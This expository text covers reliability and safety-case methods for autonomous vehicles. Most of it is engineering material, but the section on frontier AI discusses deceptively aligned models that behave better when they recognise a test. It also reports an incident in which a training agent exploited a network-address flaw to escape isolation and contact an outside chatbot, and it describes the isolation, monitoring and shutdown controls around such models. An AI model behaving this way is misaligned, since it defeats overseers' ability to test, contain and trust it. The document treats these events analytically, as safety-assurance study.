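Standards that accept past operation as evidence do not specify how much weight to give it, as Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024) points out in the doctoral thesis *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment*. The thesis examines how far to discount the old evidence and finds that unconditional improvement gives less pessimistic results in a broad range of practical situations. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) studied assessors who also have some confidence that a design contains no faults. It found that old experience could again contribute substantially, especially while the new version had driven little.

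In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that drives in the same city in winter and then in summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, which they take to justify a φ of 90%. They report that 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones.

However, their confidence figures look too high for a worst case. They report that adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios to 200 clean summer ones raises confidence from 84% to 90%. If the four possibilities in the earlier table are adapted to this example's failure rates and given probabilities of 10%, 70%, 10% and 10%, they satisfy every belief the researchers state, but confidence rises only from 83% to 85%. The exchange rate looks more reliable, since the same calculation makes 1,000 winter scenarios worth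 about 160 summer ones. The example uses the weaker form of confidence in improvement, so a long enough winter record would eventually lower confidence. It also assumes the car's software doesn't change, and the researchers leave updates to future work.

### How bad the new version could be

The expected accident rate also depends on how dangerous the new version could be if the fix made it worse. Littlewood and colleagues consider an assessor who knows the old version's exact failure rate and whose only other information is φ. If the old rate is 14 accidents per million trips and φ is 95%, the expected rate for the new version could be as high as one accident in every 20 trips. This is because the assessor gives a 5% chance that the new version is worse than the old one, and has not ruled out that it would crash on every trip.

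In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) recommends adding a backup claim, a weaker limit that would hold even if the main claim were wrong. Suppose tests of the monitor and brakes show that the delivery vehicle would have at most one accident per 1,000 trips even with a badly retrained controller. The highest expected rate then falls from 50,000 accidents per million trips to about 63.

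### Estimating φ from past fixes

Salako and colleagues suggest basing φ on how often fixes have reduced reliability in systems of similar complexity, with similar procedures for approving changes. If 2 of a company's last 40 comparable fixes made its vehicles less safe, φ would be about 95%. But 40 fixes are weak evidence. By the 3/n rule, a company would need about 60 consecutive harmless fixes to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 20 fixes are harmful, and about 300 to show that fewer than 1 in 100 are.

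The company also has to know which past fixes did harm. Suppose one of them raised the accident rate from 10 to 15 per million trips. The company would need about six million trips with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. It would miss many harmful fixes of this size, and its history would make φ look higher than it is. Aviation may have better records. Strigini announced a forthcoming analysis of Airworthiness Directives, the orders that authorities issue when they find an unsafe condition in an aircraft type already in service.

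A history of repairs to ordinary code would be a poor guide to retraining, because Li and colleagues found that updates with bulk data did not measurably improve either of the two driving planners they tested. To use a φ of 95% for retraining, a company needs a record of past retraining that supports it.

### Can a retrained network meet the condition?

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) advises that tests must use the same software version that the claim covers. It says data from earlier versions probably can't be reused for machine-learned components, because nobody can adequately explain how those components work.

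Unconditional improvement is especially hard to justify for retraining, because it requires the same φ for a very safe old version as for a poor one. Suppose retraining removes type A errors but has a 10% chance of adding 2 accidents per million trips. With the monitor, type A errors caused 4 accidents per million trips, so the new version would be safer even if the side effect occurred. But if the old version had only 1 accident per million trips in total, the fix could remove at most that one. The side effect would then make the vehicle less safe overall, so confidence in improvement would fall from 100% to 90%. A long clean record is evidence that the old version was very safe, so it would again lower confidence that the fix was an improvement.

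Salako and colleagues treat removing known defects as an improvement, however reliable the old version was. This is easier to defend for conventional code, where a repair can leave all other behavior unchanged. The delivery company could come close to meeting the subset condition by keeping the old network and adding a conventional rule that brakes in type A situations. The vehicle would then drive as before in all other situations. The main doubt would be whether the rule sometimes brakes when it should not.

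If the company must retrain, it could measure how much the new version's behaviour differs instead of assuming an improvement. *Re-estimation of software reliability after maintenance* proposes running the old and new versions on inputs chosen randomly from normal use, then updating the old reliability estimate according to how often the two behave differently. If they differed on 400 of 50,000 trips, people would have to check only those 400. The inputs must be new, because developers have already changed the software in response to the earlier tests, so rerunning them would bias the estimate.

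This method is harder to apply to a driving network than to ordinary software. Retraining may slightly change almost every steering command, so engineers would have to decide which differences matter. A small difference early in a trip can also put the vehicle in a different position later, so the old version's safe arrival is no longer evidence of how the new version would have handled the rest of the trip.

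## Writing a safety case that grows with the evidence

By this stage the delivery company has a proof about its brakes, simulation results, a record of accident-free trips and an opinion about its latest fix. A regulator needs to know what these show when taken together, so the company writes a safety case. It sets out the company's claim, its evidence and how the evidence supports the claim. Someone outside the project can then check each step.

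*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry. Engineers now also write them for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. They should begin the safety case along with the design and keep revising it until the system goes out of use.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and context

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a particular thing. Evidence is something, such as a test result, that establishes a trustworthy fact. An argument is the rule that leads from evidence or smaller claims to the claim. The context specifies which system the claim is about and where it applies.

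Here is a fragment of the delivery vehicle's case before the fix for type A:

- Claim: the vehicle has fewer than 60 accidents per million trips, with 95% confidence.
- Context: version 1 of the controller, the current monitor, the mapped routes, no snow.
- Evidence: 50,000 trips in these conditions without an accident.
- Argument: the 3/n rule, which gives this limit for 50,000 clean trips.
- Side claims: the company recorded every accident, the trips were typical of those in service, and nobody changed the vehicle along the way.

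*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) defines side claims as the extra assumptions that an argument needs. Writers tend to leave them out because the step from "no accidents so far" to "few accidents in future" seems obvious. But each side claim could be false and needs its own evidence, such as a comparison of the test routes with customers' orders.

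Engineers often draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with rectangles for claims and circles for evidence. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in this notation. A diagram makes it easy to spot claims with nothing under them, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning is good.

### The case before and after the fix

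The company now retrains the controller to remove type A errors, producing version 2. The monitor, the braking code and the routes stay the same.

| Claim | Support for version 1 | Position for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle has fewer than 60 accidents per million trips | 50,000 trips without an accident | Argue again, because version 2 has not driven yet |
| The vehicle brakes in time once it has located an obstacle | Proof about the conventional braking code | Stands, if the brakes and load are also the same |
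| The monitor stops at least 90% of type A errors | It stopped 190 of 200 staged errors | Replace with a claim that type A errors are rarer than before |
| The monitor stops at least 80% of all dangerous errors | Staged errors, mixed as version 1 made them | Argue again, using errors that version 2 makes |
| No other dangerous error is common | Hazard analysis, simulation and test trips | Argue again, because retraining may have added errors |
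| Which rare errors remain, and how much harm they do | Unknown | Still unknown |

The fourth row is the easiest to overlook because nobody has changed the monitor. If the fix is clean, the monitor's coverage has dropped from 86% to 50%, even though version 2 is safer than version 1. If the company edited only the row about type A errors, its case would contain a claim about its main backup that was true of version 1 but is now false.

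Version 1's trips can still count in the new case, but only if the company also supports the claim that version 2 is at least as safe as version 1. Once version 2 has its own driving record, the company can rely on that instead. After 120,000 trips without an accident, the company could lower the limit from 60 to 25 accidents per million trips. But the last row would stay blank, because a clean record doesn't show what the rare errors are or who they would hurt.

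### Tests that could not have failed

A safety case can contain a lot of evidence that shouldn't convince anyone. Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander's 2017 paper *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* describes safety work that makes people more confident without telling them much about how safe the system is. Some of this work could not have revealed a problem even if one existed.

Passing a test is stronger evidence that a fix worked when a vehicle with a failed fix would be unlikely to pass. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the fix worked, and a vehicle with a successful fix always passes. A pass raises the assessor's confidence to only 51% if a vehicle with a failed fix would also pass 95% of the time, but to 91% if it would pass just 10% of the time, even though the two test reports could look identical.

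The company kept a runnable copy of version 1, which makes type A errors, so it can check whether its test detects them. If version 1 also passes the test, version 2's pass is no evidence that those errors were fixed. The company has no such copy for failures it has never seen, but it can plant other kinds of faults, for example by blinding a sensor, and count how many its tests detect.

### Building confidence by removing doubts

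John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University propose organising the whole case around what could be wrong with it. In their approach, now known as eliminative argumentation, confidence in a claim grows as people find specific reasons to doubt it and remove them. These reasons are called defeaters. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, divide them into three kinds, using the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird:

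| Defeater | What it attacks | Tweety | Delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Tweety is a penguin | It had 30 accidents in its last 100,000 trips |
| Undermining | The evidence | Tweety is a bat | Staff did not record minor accidents |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Tweety is too young to fly | The test routes avoided busy streets |

An undercutting defeater can be hard to notice, because the evidence is true and the claim may be true too. The vehicle did complete 50,000 trips without an accident, but if those trips avoided busy streets, they don't show what will happen there.

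Goodenough and colleagues' longer example is the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The evidence is an expert review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user mistakes. They raise six doubts. The experts may have reviewed an old design, or reviewed it badly. The logs may be inaccurate, or cover too few trials, unusual users or unusual conditions. They treat the first four doubts as settled and leave the last two open, which they write as 4|6 and read as "four out of six".

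On this view, a successful test counts only if it removes a doubt. Another 50,000 trips on the same quiet routes would remove doubt about whether the vehicle has driven enough, but not about how it handles busy streets. A company that plans its tests from a list of doubts is therefore less likely to spend money confirming what it already knows.

Goodenough and colleagues admit that anyone can raise doubts forever. In practice, people stop when they find no further doubt credible, and they record in the safety case where they stopped so that a reviewer can disagree.

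### Nine doubts out of ten

If the company has removed nine of the ten doubts on its list, it can't conclude that its claim is 90% likely to be true. Goodenough and colleagues likewise write that their score of 4|6 is not a fraction and has little or nothing to do with the probability that the claim is true.

Suppose, for example, that nine of the doubts each have a 1% chance of making the claim false, the tenth has a 30% chance, and all ten are independent. The company completely removes nine of the ten.

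| | The 30% doubt is left | A 1% doubt is left |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 9 out of 10 | 9 out of 10 |
| Chance that the claim is true, if the list is complete | 70% | 99% |
| The same, with a 10% chance that an unlisted problem makes it false | 63% | 89% |

The score is also easy to inflate. If the company splits each of its nine settled doubts in two, its score rises from 9 out of 10 to 18 out of 19 without the company learning anything. Goodenough and colleagues consider the score less interesting than the remaining doubts, which people can use to decide what to work on next.

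Unlisted doubts are harder to handle. The keypad example deals with them by listing one more doubt, that the designers may not have identified every relevant error. Listing it is honest, but nobody can remove this doubt completely. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) acknowledge this in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, comparing the search for defeaters with hazard analysis, which is unlikely ever to find every hazard. A score of ten out of ten therefore means that someone either left this doubt off the list or marked it resolved too easily.

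The company can estimate how incomplete its list is. Suppose two teams list doubts without consulting each other. The first finds eight, the second finds six, and four appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's doubts. If it also found about half of all doubts, the total is about 12, and two are missing from the combined list of ten. The estimate is probably too low, because people with the same training tend to miss the same things. Using a team from outside the company would make the estimate more reliable.

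#### Should a safety case have a confidence score?

Other researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in a whole case from numbers attached to its parts. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed such methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017) and found little evidence that they give trustworthy answers. Supporters usually presented an example with a plausible result, but Graydon and Holloway constructed other examples with implausible results. *Defeater Cards* (2026) adds that people can manipulate such numbers to create an illusion of rigour.

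More support for a claim does not always justify more confidence in it, though many scores assume it does. Goodenough and colleagues describe work by Littlewood and Wright in which two separate lines of support, such as a proof and a set of tests, can together justify less confidence than one alone, because the second may cast doubt on something the first relied on. For example, if tests show the monitor missing obstacles that a proof assumes it detects, the company should trust the proof less.

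These objections apply to some numbers in a safety case more than others. The limit of 60 accidents per million trips comes from counting trips, and anyone can check the calculation and dispute its assumptions. A figure such as "87% confident in the hazard analysis" often has no comparable count or calculation to check. Refusing to give any number is also a problem, because doubt about the argument can account for nearly all of the expected risk, as "Testing for rare failures" explained. An assessor could reasonably state a range for that doubt, try the calculation at both ends, and reject the claim if it holds only at the optimistic end.

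### How Assurance 2.0 deals with defeaters

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) keeps the usual structure of claims, arguments and evidence but adds a systematic search for defeaters. It argues directly that the main claim is true and uses defeaters to test that argument, whereas eliminative argumentation tries to refute every reason the claim could be false.

Each defeater can be developed into a small case that either confirms or refutes the doubt. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* explains that the answer to a doubt may raise further doubts, and that the whole exchange stays in the case for later reviewers. Developers can also write a counter-case, which argues for the opposite of the main claim.

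One doubt about the delivery vehicle is that its test routes avoided busy streets. The company checks and finds that only 2% of test trips used busy streets, while 10% of customers' orders involve them, so the doubt is justified. The company can drive more test trips on busy streets, keep the vehicle off them, make a weaker safety claim, or accept the doubt and explain why.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, stress that a case is incomplete until its writers have dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. They suggest ranking the doubts so that, when a new threat appears after release, people investigate the most serious doubts first.

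A careless or hurried team can make mistakes when deciding whether to accept or dismiss a doubt. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording the reason for each dismissal and the assumptions behind it. For instance, if the company dismissed the doubt about busy streets because it delivered only in the suburbs, anyone who later planned a service in the city centre would find that assumption and reconsider the doubt.

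### Cases written to reassure

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's manufacturer, an independent adviser and the Ministry of Defence had all worked on its safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. The fire probably started when fuel reached a hot pipe, a danger the safety case had missed.

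The people who wrote the case treated it as paperwork because they assumed that the Nimrod was safe after some 30 years of successful flying. According to the review, the manufacturer handed the work over with more than 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make the scale of this clear to its customer. Having every part of the structure described above does not by itself prevent this, because open entries in a hazard log are useful only if someone with the power to ground the aircraft reads them.

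Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that setting out to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson argues that engineers with this goal will look for evidence that the system is safe and interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. Leveson would rather have engineers look for ways in which the system could be unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis.

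Eliminative argumentation is partly a response to this bias. BlackBerry QNX makes software for cars and other machines. Its *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes asking the engineer who writes the case to argue that the system is unsafe. An engineer who wants to succeed at that task will look for faults, so the bias helps to find them.

That reply answers only part of the objection. The engineers who list the doubts usually also decide when they have answered them. The release date may be close by then, and they can still be too generous to their own system at this later step. It would help if a different team, whose success doesn't depend on the release, had to agree before anyone closed a doubt. The record of dismissed doubts would then show how often the two teams disagreed, and a safety case in which they never did would deserve suspicion.

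Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with shorter "risk cases" focused on what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this idea. They instead propose tying the safety case closely to the work of finding and reducing risks, so that it doesn't become "paper safety", their term for a document that merely approves decisions people have already made. This reply is compatible with Leveson's objection. If engineers do the hazard analysis first and base their claims on its results, the case is less likely to mislead them.

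### Updating the case from operation

In the Nimrod safety case, 30 years of flying served as an excuse for a poor analysis. Operating experience can also give a developer reason to revise a safety case, if the developer decides in advance which observations would count against it.

UL 4600, the standard for autonomous vehicles, requires developers to maintain a safety case for as long as the vehicle is in use, and asks them to track safety performance indicators. Koopman, who helped write the standard, explains that each indicator is a measurement with a limit, and that crossing the limit means a particular claim in the case is false. The developer then has to find out why, even if nobody got hurt.

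Suppose the delivery company claims that its monitor has to stop no more than 20 dangerous errors per million trips. That is an average of at most two in 100,000 trips. If the monitor stops seven in that many trips, the company has strong evidence against the claim, because a vehicle exactly at the limit would produce seven or more only about once in 220 such periods. The company learns this before any accident. A low count would still be weak evidence of safety.

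Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli took the idea further in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-life Safety Assurance* (2015). They propose that developers identify the uncertain assumptions in a case, monitor data about them, analyse what the data imply for the claims, and change the system or the case in response. Software can automate some of this if the case records which claims depend on which assumptions.

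The braking guarantee shows how those links help. The claim that the vehicle stops within 15 metres depends on the assumption that it slows by at least 5 metres per second every second. If worn brakes reduce that figure to 4.6, the vehicle needs about 16 metres to stop, so the claim is false. But the sensors detect stationary obstacles 20 metres ahead, so the claim that the vehicle won't hit one still holds. A company without these links would have to choose between grounding the vehicle unnecessarily and running it without knowing whether it could still stop in time.

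Automatic updating works only for claims that someone has written down and linked to a measurement. If the vehicle fails to recognise a new kind of electric scooter, the indicators may not change until the monitor intervenes or somebody gets hurt. People therefore still have to read incident reports and check whether each one raises a doubt that isn't on the list. Frequent updates also make it harder to know what a regulator has approved. The company should keep every version of the case and mark which changes are routine and which alter a claim the approval relied on.

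### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

Developers of general-purpose AI systems, such as large language models, have begun to adopt the method. Lee and colleagues explain that the classical version doesn't fit because developers discover much of what a language model can do only after training it. They therefore can't list its hazards from a specification, as engineers can for an aircraft's control system, which they specify before building.

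Correct behaviour is also harder to define. Lee and colleagues apply their method to a government system that helps evaluate tenders, where people have to judge quality and may disagree. The usual fallback is to claim that the AI is no worse than the existing process, but nobody may ever have measured how good that process was, and all the uncertainty about it carries over to the comparison.

Many organisations also build products on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. The move from version 1 to version 2 in the delivery vehicle's table can then happen overnight, and the product's owner may not know that the evidence is out of date. The owner can reduce this risk by paying for a fixed version, or by running the same tests every day and treating an unexplained change in the results as a defeater.

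#### Testing the finished model is only part of the case

Feakins and colleagues complain instead that most published work on safety cases for the most advanced AI concentrates on whether a finished model does dangerous things in tests. They point out that an airliner is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because test aircraft didn't crash.

Their own outline starts from the claim that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and covers two hazards. The model might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it might be deceptively aligned, meaning it appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. For each hazard, the developer has to justify what it did during development, at release and after release. For weapons, for example, it would explain why it couldn't remove all the dangerous information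 from the training data, what further training it used to make the model refuse harmful requests, and what risk remained. A named person would then decide whether to accept that risk.

As with aircraft, an AI developer that looks for danger only at the end has fewer and more expensive ways to remove it. But aircraft engineers can usually predict what a thicker wing spar will do, whereas AI developers often have to test a model to learn what a change in training did. A record of careful decisions is weak support for a claim if nobody can show that the decisions worked. An AI system's development history can help explain test results and suggest where to look for problems, but it is weaker evidence than an aircraft's development history.

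Feakins and colleagues also found safety cases that lack basic parts. In one published framework, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two. A reader can't tell whether the tests were hard enough, or whether a more skilled attacker would get better results from the same model.

If extinction or a similar disaster counts as infinite harm, any chance of it, however small, gives an infinite risk. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British ALARP test, which weighs the cost of further measures against the risk they would remove. The test works only if the assessor treats the harm as very large but finite. If the harm were infinite, no cost would be out of proportion to it, and the developer could never release anything.

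Some AI safety researchers doubt that safety cases are worth writing. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that they have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a good safety case organises this kind of evidence, and that the criticism applies to paper safety. That answer is less reassuring given the Nimrod, whose safety case came from an industry with long experience of the method.

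*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, which Ibrahim Habli and colleagues published in 2025, proposes one structure for safety cases covering both narrow and general-purpose AI. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety against other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects the technical argument about the model to the organisation and people around it, and a grounded case uses established safety practice, including attention to context. For the most advanced models, the structure adds an argument about dangerous abilities that emerge in training. This breadth helps because a model that is harmless in a laboratory may do harm in a hospital. It also makes the case longer, which makes reviewers more likely to approve it without reading it.

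#### OpenAI's move towards safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a very advanced model learns by trial and error. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft when each new level of capability can bring surprises. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that, under the guidelines, several senior managers review the case and any one of them can veto the training run. The guidelines would also hold the managers in charge of a run accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews.

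OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes layers of protection for each stage of a model's life, including training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous actions and monitoring what it does. A model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI relies mostly on isolating and monitoring the model during research, because it doesn't think it can yet rely on the model's good behaviour to prevent harm. Once staff or the public use the model outside that isolation, OpenAI has to rely more on the model's behaviour. A safety case for the later stages therefore couldn't simply reuse the evidence from the research stage.

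An incident that September shows how evidence from operation can refute a claim in a safety case. OpenAI was training its models without internet access, but on 20 September an agent found a flaw in the system that looks up network addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. The incident was a rebutting defeater for any claim that models in training could not reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, and added blocks at two independent layers. The incident also bore on a second claim about how quickly people can intervene. OpenAI's research systems can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, not counting the time people take to give the order.

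Internal vetoes and reviews don't fully answer Leveson's objection, since the reviewers work for a company that wants the training to continue. The value of these checks depends on whether anyone ever says no, which outside assessors could judge more easily if the company published how many runs its managers had delayed or stopped, and why.

#### What carries over from vehicles

The parts of the method that concern reasoning carry over well to language models. A developer that retrains a model has to ask which claims still hold, as the delivery company does. It can check that a test works by running it on a model with a known fault, and it can keep a list of doubts and let outsiders add to it.

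The numbers carry over less well to a general-purpose model. The delivery vehicle makes one kind of trip in a mapped area, so its future trips resemble its past ones. People use a general-purpose model for tasks that its developer never considered, and some of them are trying to make it do harm. A failure on one in a million ordinary requests would look negligible in a random sample, but a person who discovers the request that causes it can repeat it at will and share it with others. The 3/n rule is little help in estimating that person's chance of success.

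Deceptive alignment adds a doubt that has no real equivalent in the delivery vehicle's case. If a model can recognise a test and behave better during it, more tests of the same kind do not strengthen the safety claim, because they all share the same undercutting defeater. The developer needs evidence that the defeater would not affect, such as measurements of the model's internal workings or records of its behaviour when it had no sign of being tested. Otherwise, the developer has to base the claim on safeguards that would still work if the model were deceptive.

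## Releasing in stages and checking fixes in service

Some failures appear only when many copies of a vehicle drive on public roads, however carefully the company has tested it. Companies therefore tend to start with a few vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how quickly a company can expand its fleet without exceeding a risk it chose in advance.

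### How much further driving a clean record allows

Showing that a car is as safe as a human driver over its whole life can take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Bishop and colleagues make a smaller claim, that a fleet will probably have no accident in its next stretch of driving. The confidence horizon is the longest stretch for which an assessor can make this claim at a chosen level of confidence. Every accident-free trip extends the horizon, so the company can run the fleet for a while, recalculate the horizon and continue.

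The only prior belief the assessor has to supply is the probability that the vehicle has no fault that could ever cause an accident. Suppose this is 92%, and the company wants to drive five times as far as it already has. That leaves an 8% chance that the vehicle has such a fault, and the assessor doesn't know how often it would cause accidents. As in the worst-case limit on what remains after testing and repair, the most worrying fault is one that causes accidents neither very often nor very rarely.

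Let u be the chance that a faulty vehicle would have come this far without an accident. The past and future driving together are six times as long as the past driving alone, so the chance of completing all of it is u⁶. Given the clean record so far, the chance of no accident in the next stretch is:

(0.92 + 0.08 × u⁶) / (0.92 + 0.08 × u)

This is lowest, at 95%, when u is about 0.69. With 92% prior confidence, the company can therefore drive five times as far again and be at least 95% confident of having no accident, however often the possible fault would cause one.

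Nobody could claim 92% confidence that a learned controller for city streets has no faults at all. For such cars, Bishop and colleagues use an approximation that works only for a short early period, when a very low accident rate is almost as good as zero. In their example, an assessor is 80% confident that a test car causes no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres. Each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, and the assessor will accept a 10% chance of an accident at each stage. The clean record then allows three times as much further driving:

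| Month | Cars | Car-months driven so far | Further car-months allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the company stops expanding after the third month, nine cars will take about 4.3 months to use up the 39 car-months.

The calculation doesn't cover the first month, because there is no record yet. The assessor starts with 20% doubt about the car, twice the 10% risk they are willing to accept, so the company would need some other protection then, such as a safety driver. The 10% limit applies to each stage separately. Over all the stages, the chance of an accident could be as high as the original 20%, or very slightly more.

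### Why a growing fleet uses up the allowance sooner

The allowance is an amount of driving, so a larger fleet uses it up sooner. Bishop and colleagues describe a company that runs five vehicles on a restricted site for two years, or 120 vehicle-months. With 92% prior confidence, it may drive another 600 vehicle-months, which would take five vehicles ten years. If the company adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet will use up that allowance in about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the horizon above 15 months.

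If a fleet starts from nothing and adds vehicles at a constant rate, its total driving increases with the square of time. Suppose the clean record allows five times as much further driving as the fleet has already done. The total can then grow to six times its present level, which it reaches when the fleet has been operating for √6, or about 2.45, times as long as it has now. The allowance therefore lasts 1.45 times as long as the fleet has been operating, compared with five times as long for a fleet of constant size. The table shows the result for other allowances after 12 months without an accident, at 95% confidence.

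| Further driving, as a multiple of past driving | Prior confidence needed | Constant fleet: months allowed | Steadily growing fleet: months allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 82% | 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 88% | 24 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 92% | 60 | 17.4 |
| 10 | 93% | 120 | 27.8 |

The growth rate doesn't affect the last column as long as it stays constant, but a sudden change does. In another of their examples, a fleet has grown steadily for five years and has a horizon of 7.2 years. When the company quadruples production, the horizon drops to 4.5 years and takes three years without an accident to recover.

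The second column shows how much of the final confidence existed before the driving record was counted. To drive 100 times as far as it already has, the company would need prior confidence of about 95%, so the record would have added almost nothing to its confidence.

### What ends the calculation

A single accident caused by the vehicle's driving reduces the confidence to zero, because it proves that the vehicle has a fault. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when an accident would be a strong warning. But even a vehicle with an acceptable accident rate will eventually have one. The delivery vehicle, with 10 accidents per million trips, has about a 10% chance of an accident in its first 10,000 trips and about a 50% chance by 70,000. A large fleet therefore has to rely on measured accident rates instead.

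Like other methods that rely on a driving record, this one assumes that the vehicle and the conditions it drives in stay the same. A company that updates its software every few weeks must therefore first show that the updates don't make the vehicle less safe (see "Using earlier safe operation as evidence after a fix").

The company must also decide which events to count. Bishop and colleagues would usually prefer to count every failure that could have caused an accident, but they accept that the logs may reliably record only serious accidents. A fleet with no serious accidents can still have had many failures that could have caused one.

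### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, also expands in steps, from closed courses to phased testing on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Its cars have driven far enough for outsiders to compare their crash rate with that of human drivers.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in 2026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203. If crashes are independent and the human rate is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 60% to 76%.

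Waymo's own figures are more favourable. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the company said in September 2026 that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. These numbers imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with 1,026 expected for human drivers. With that many crashes, chance could account for only two or three percentage points either way. Waymo also puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%.

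A mismatched benchmark is a bigger worry than chance. The IIHS result would disappear only if the human rate were about three times too high for the streets where Waymo drives. That would be a large error, but road types can differ by more, as the fivefold range in Pennsylvania's fatality rates showed. The advantage may also vary by city. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin, Texas, as an exception.

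Empty cars also make Waymo's injury figures harder to compare with those of human drivers. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from California's official data, that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives carry no passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to hurt, while a car with a human driver always has at least one occupant, so Waymo would have somewhat fewer injury crashes per mile even if it drove no better than people do. This doesn't affect injuries to pedestrians, or counts that include crashes without injuries.

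Raw crash counts can make a growing fleet look less safe even as its crash rate falls. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but the number per mile fell and most were minor. For example, if crashes triple while mileage quadruples, the rate per mile falls by a quarter.

Waymo's record is good evidence that its cars have had fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, though the size of the difference is less certain. The evidence about deaths is weaker. Kalra and Paddock's method requires 275 million miles without a death to show that cars match the average human death rate, and Waymo's 271 million miles come close to that distance. But those miles were driven on many software versions, and the method assumes that the car never changes. Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that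 a single update can affect safety.

### The school bus fix

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses but drove on too early.

Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars not to get in the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and for some time this feature did not cause the problem. A software release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to clear the way.

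The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first incident that Waymo knows of happened on 22 September, so no one had noticed the problem during the earlier, limited stage of the rollout. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

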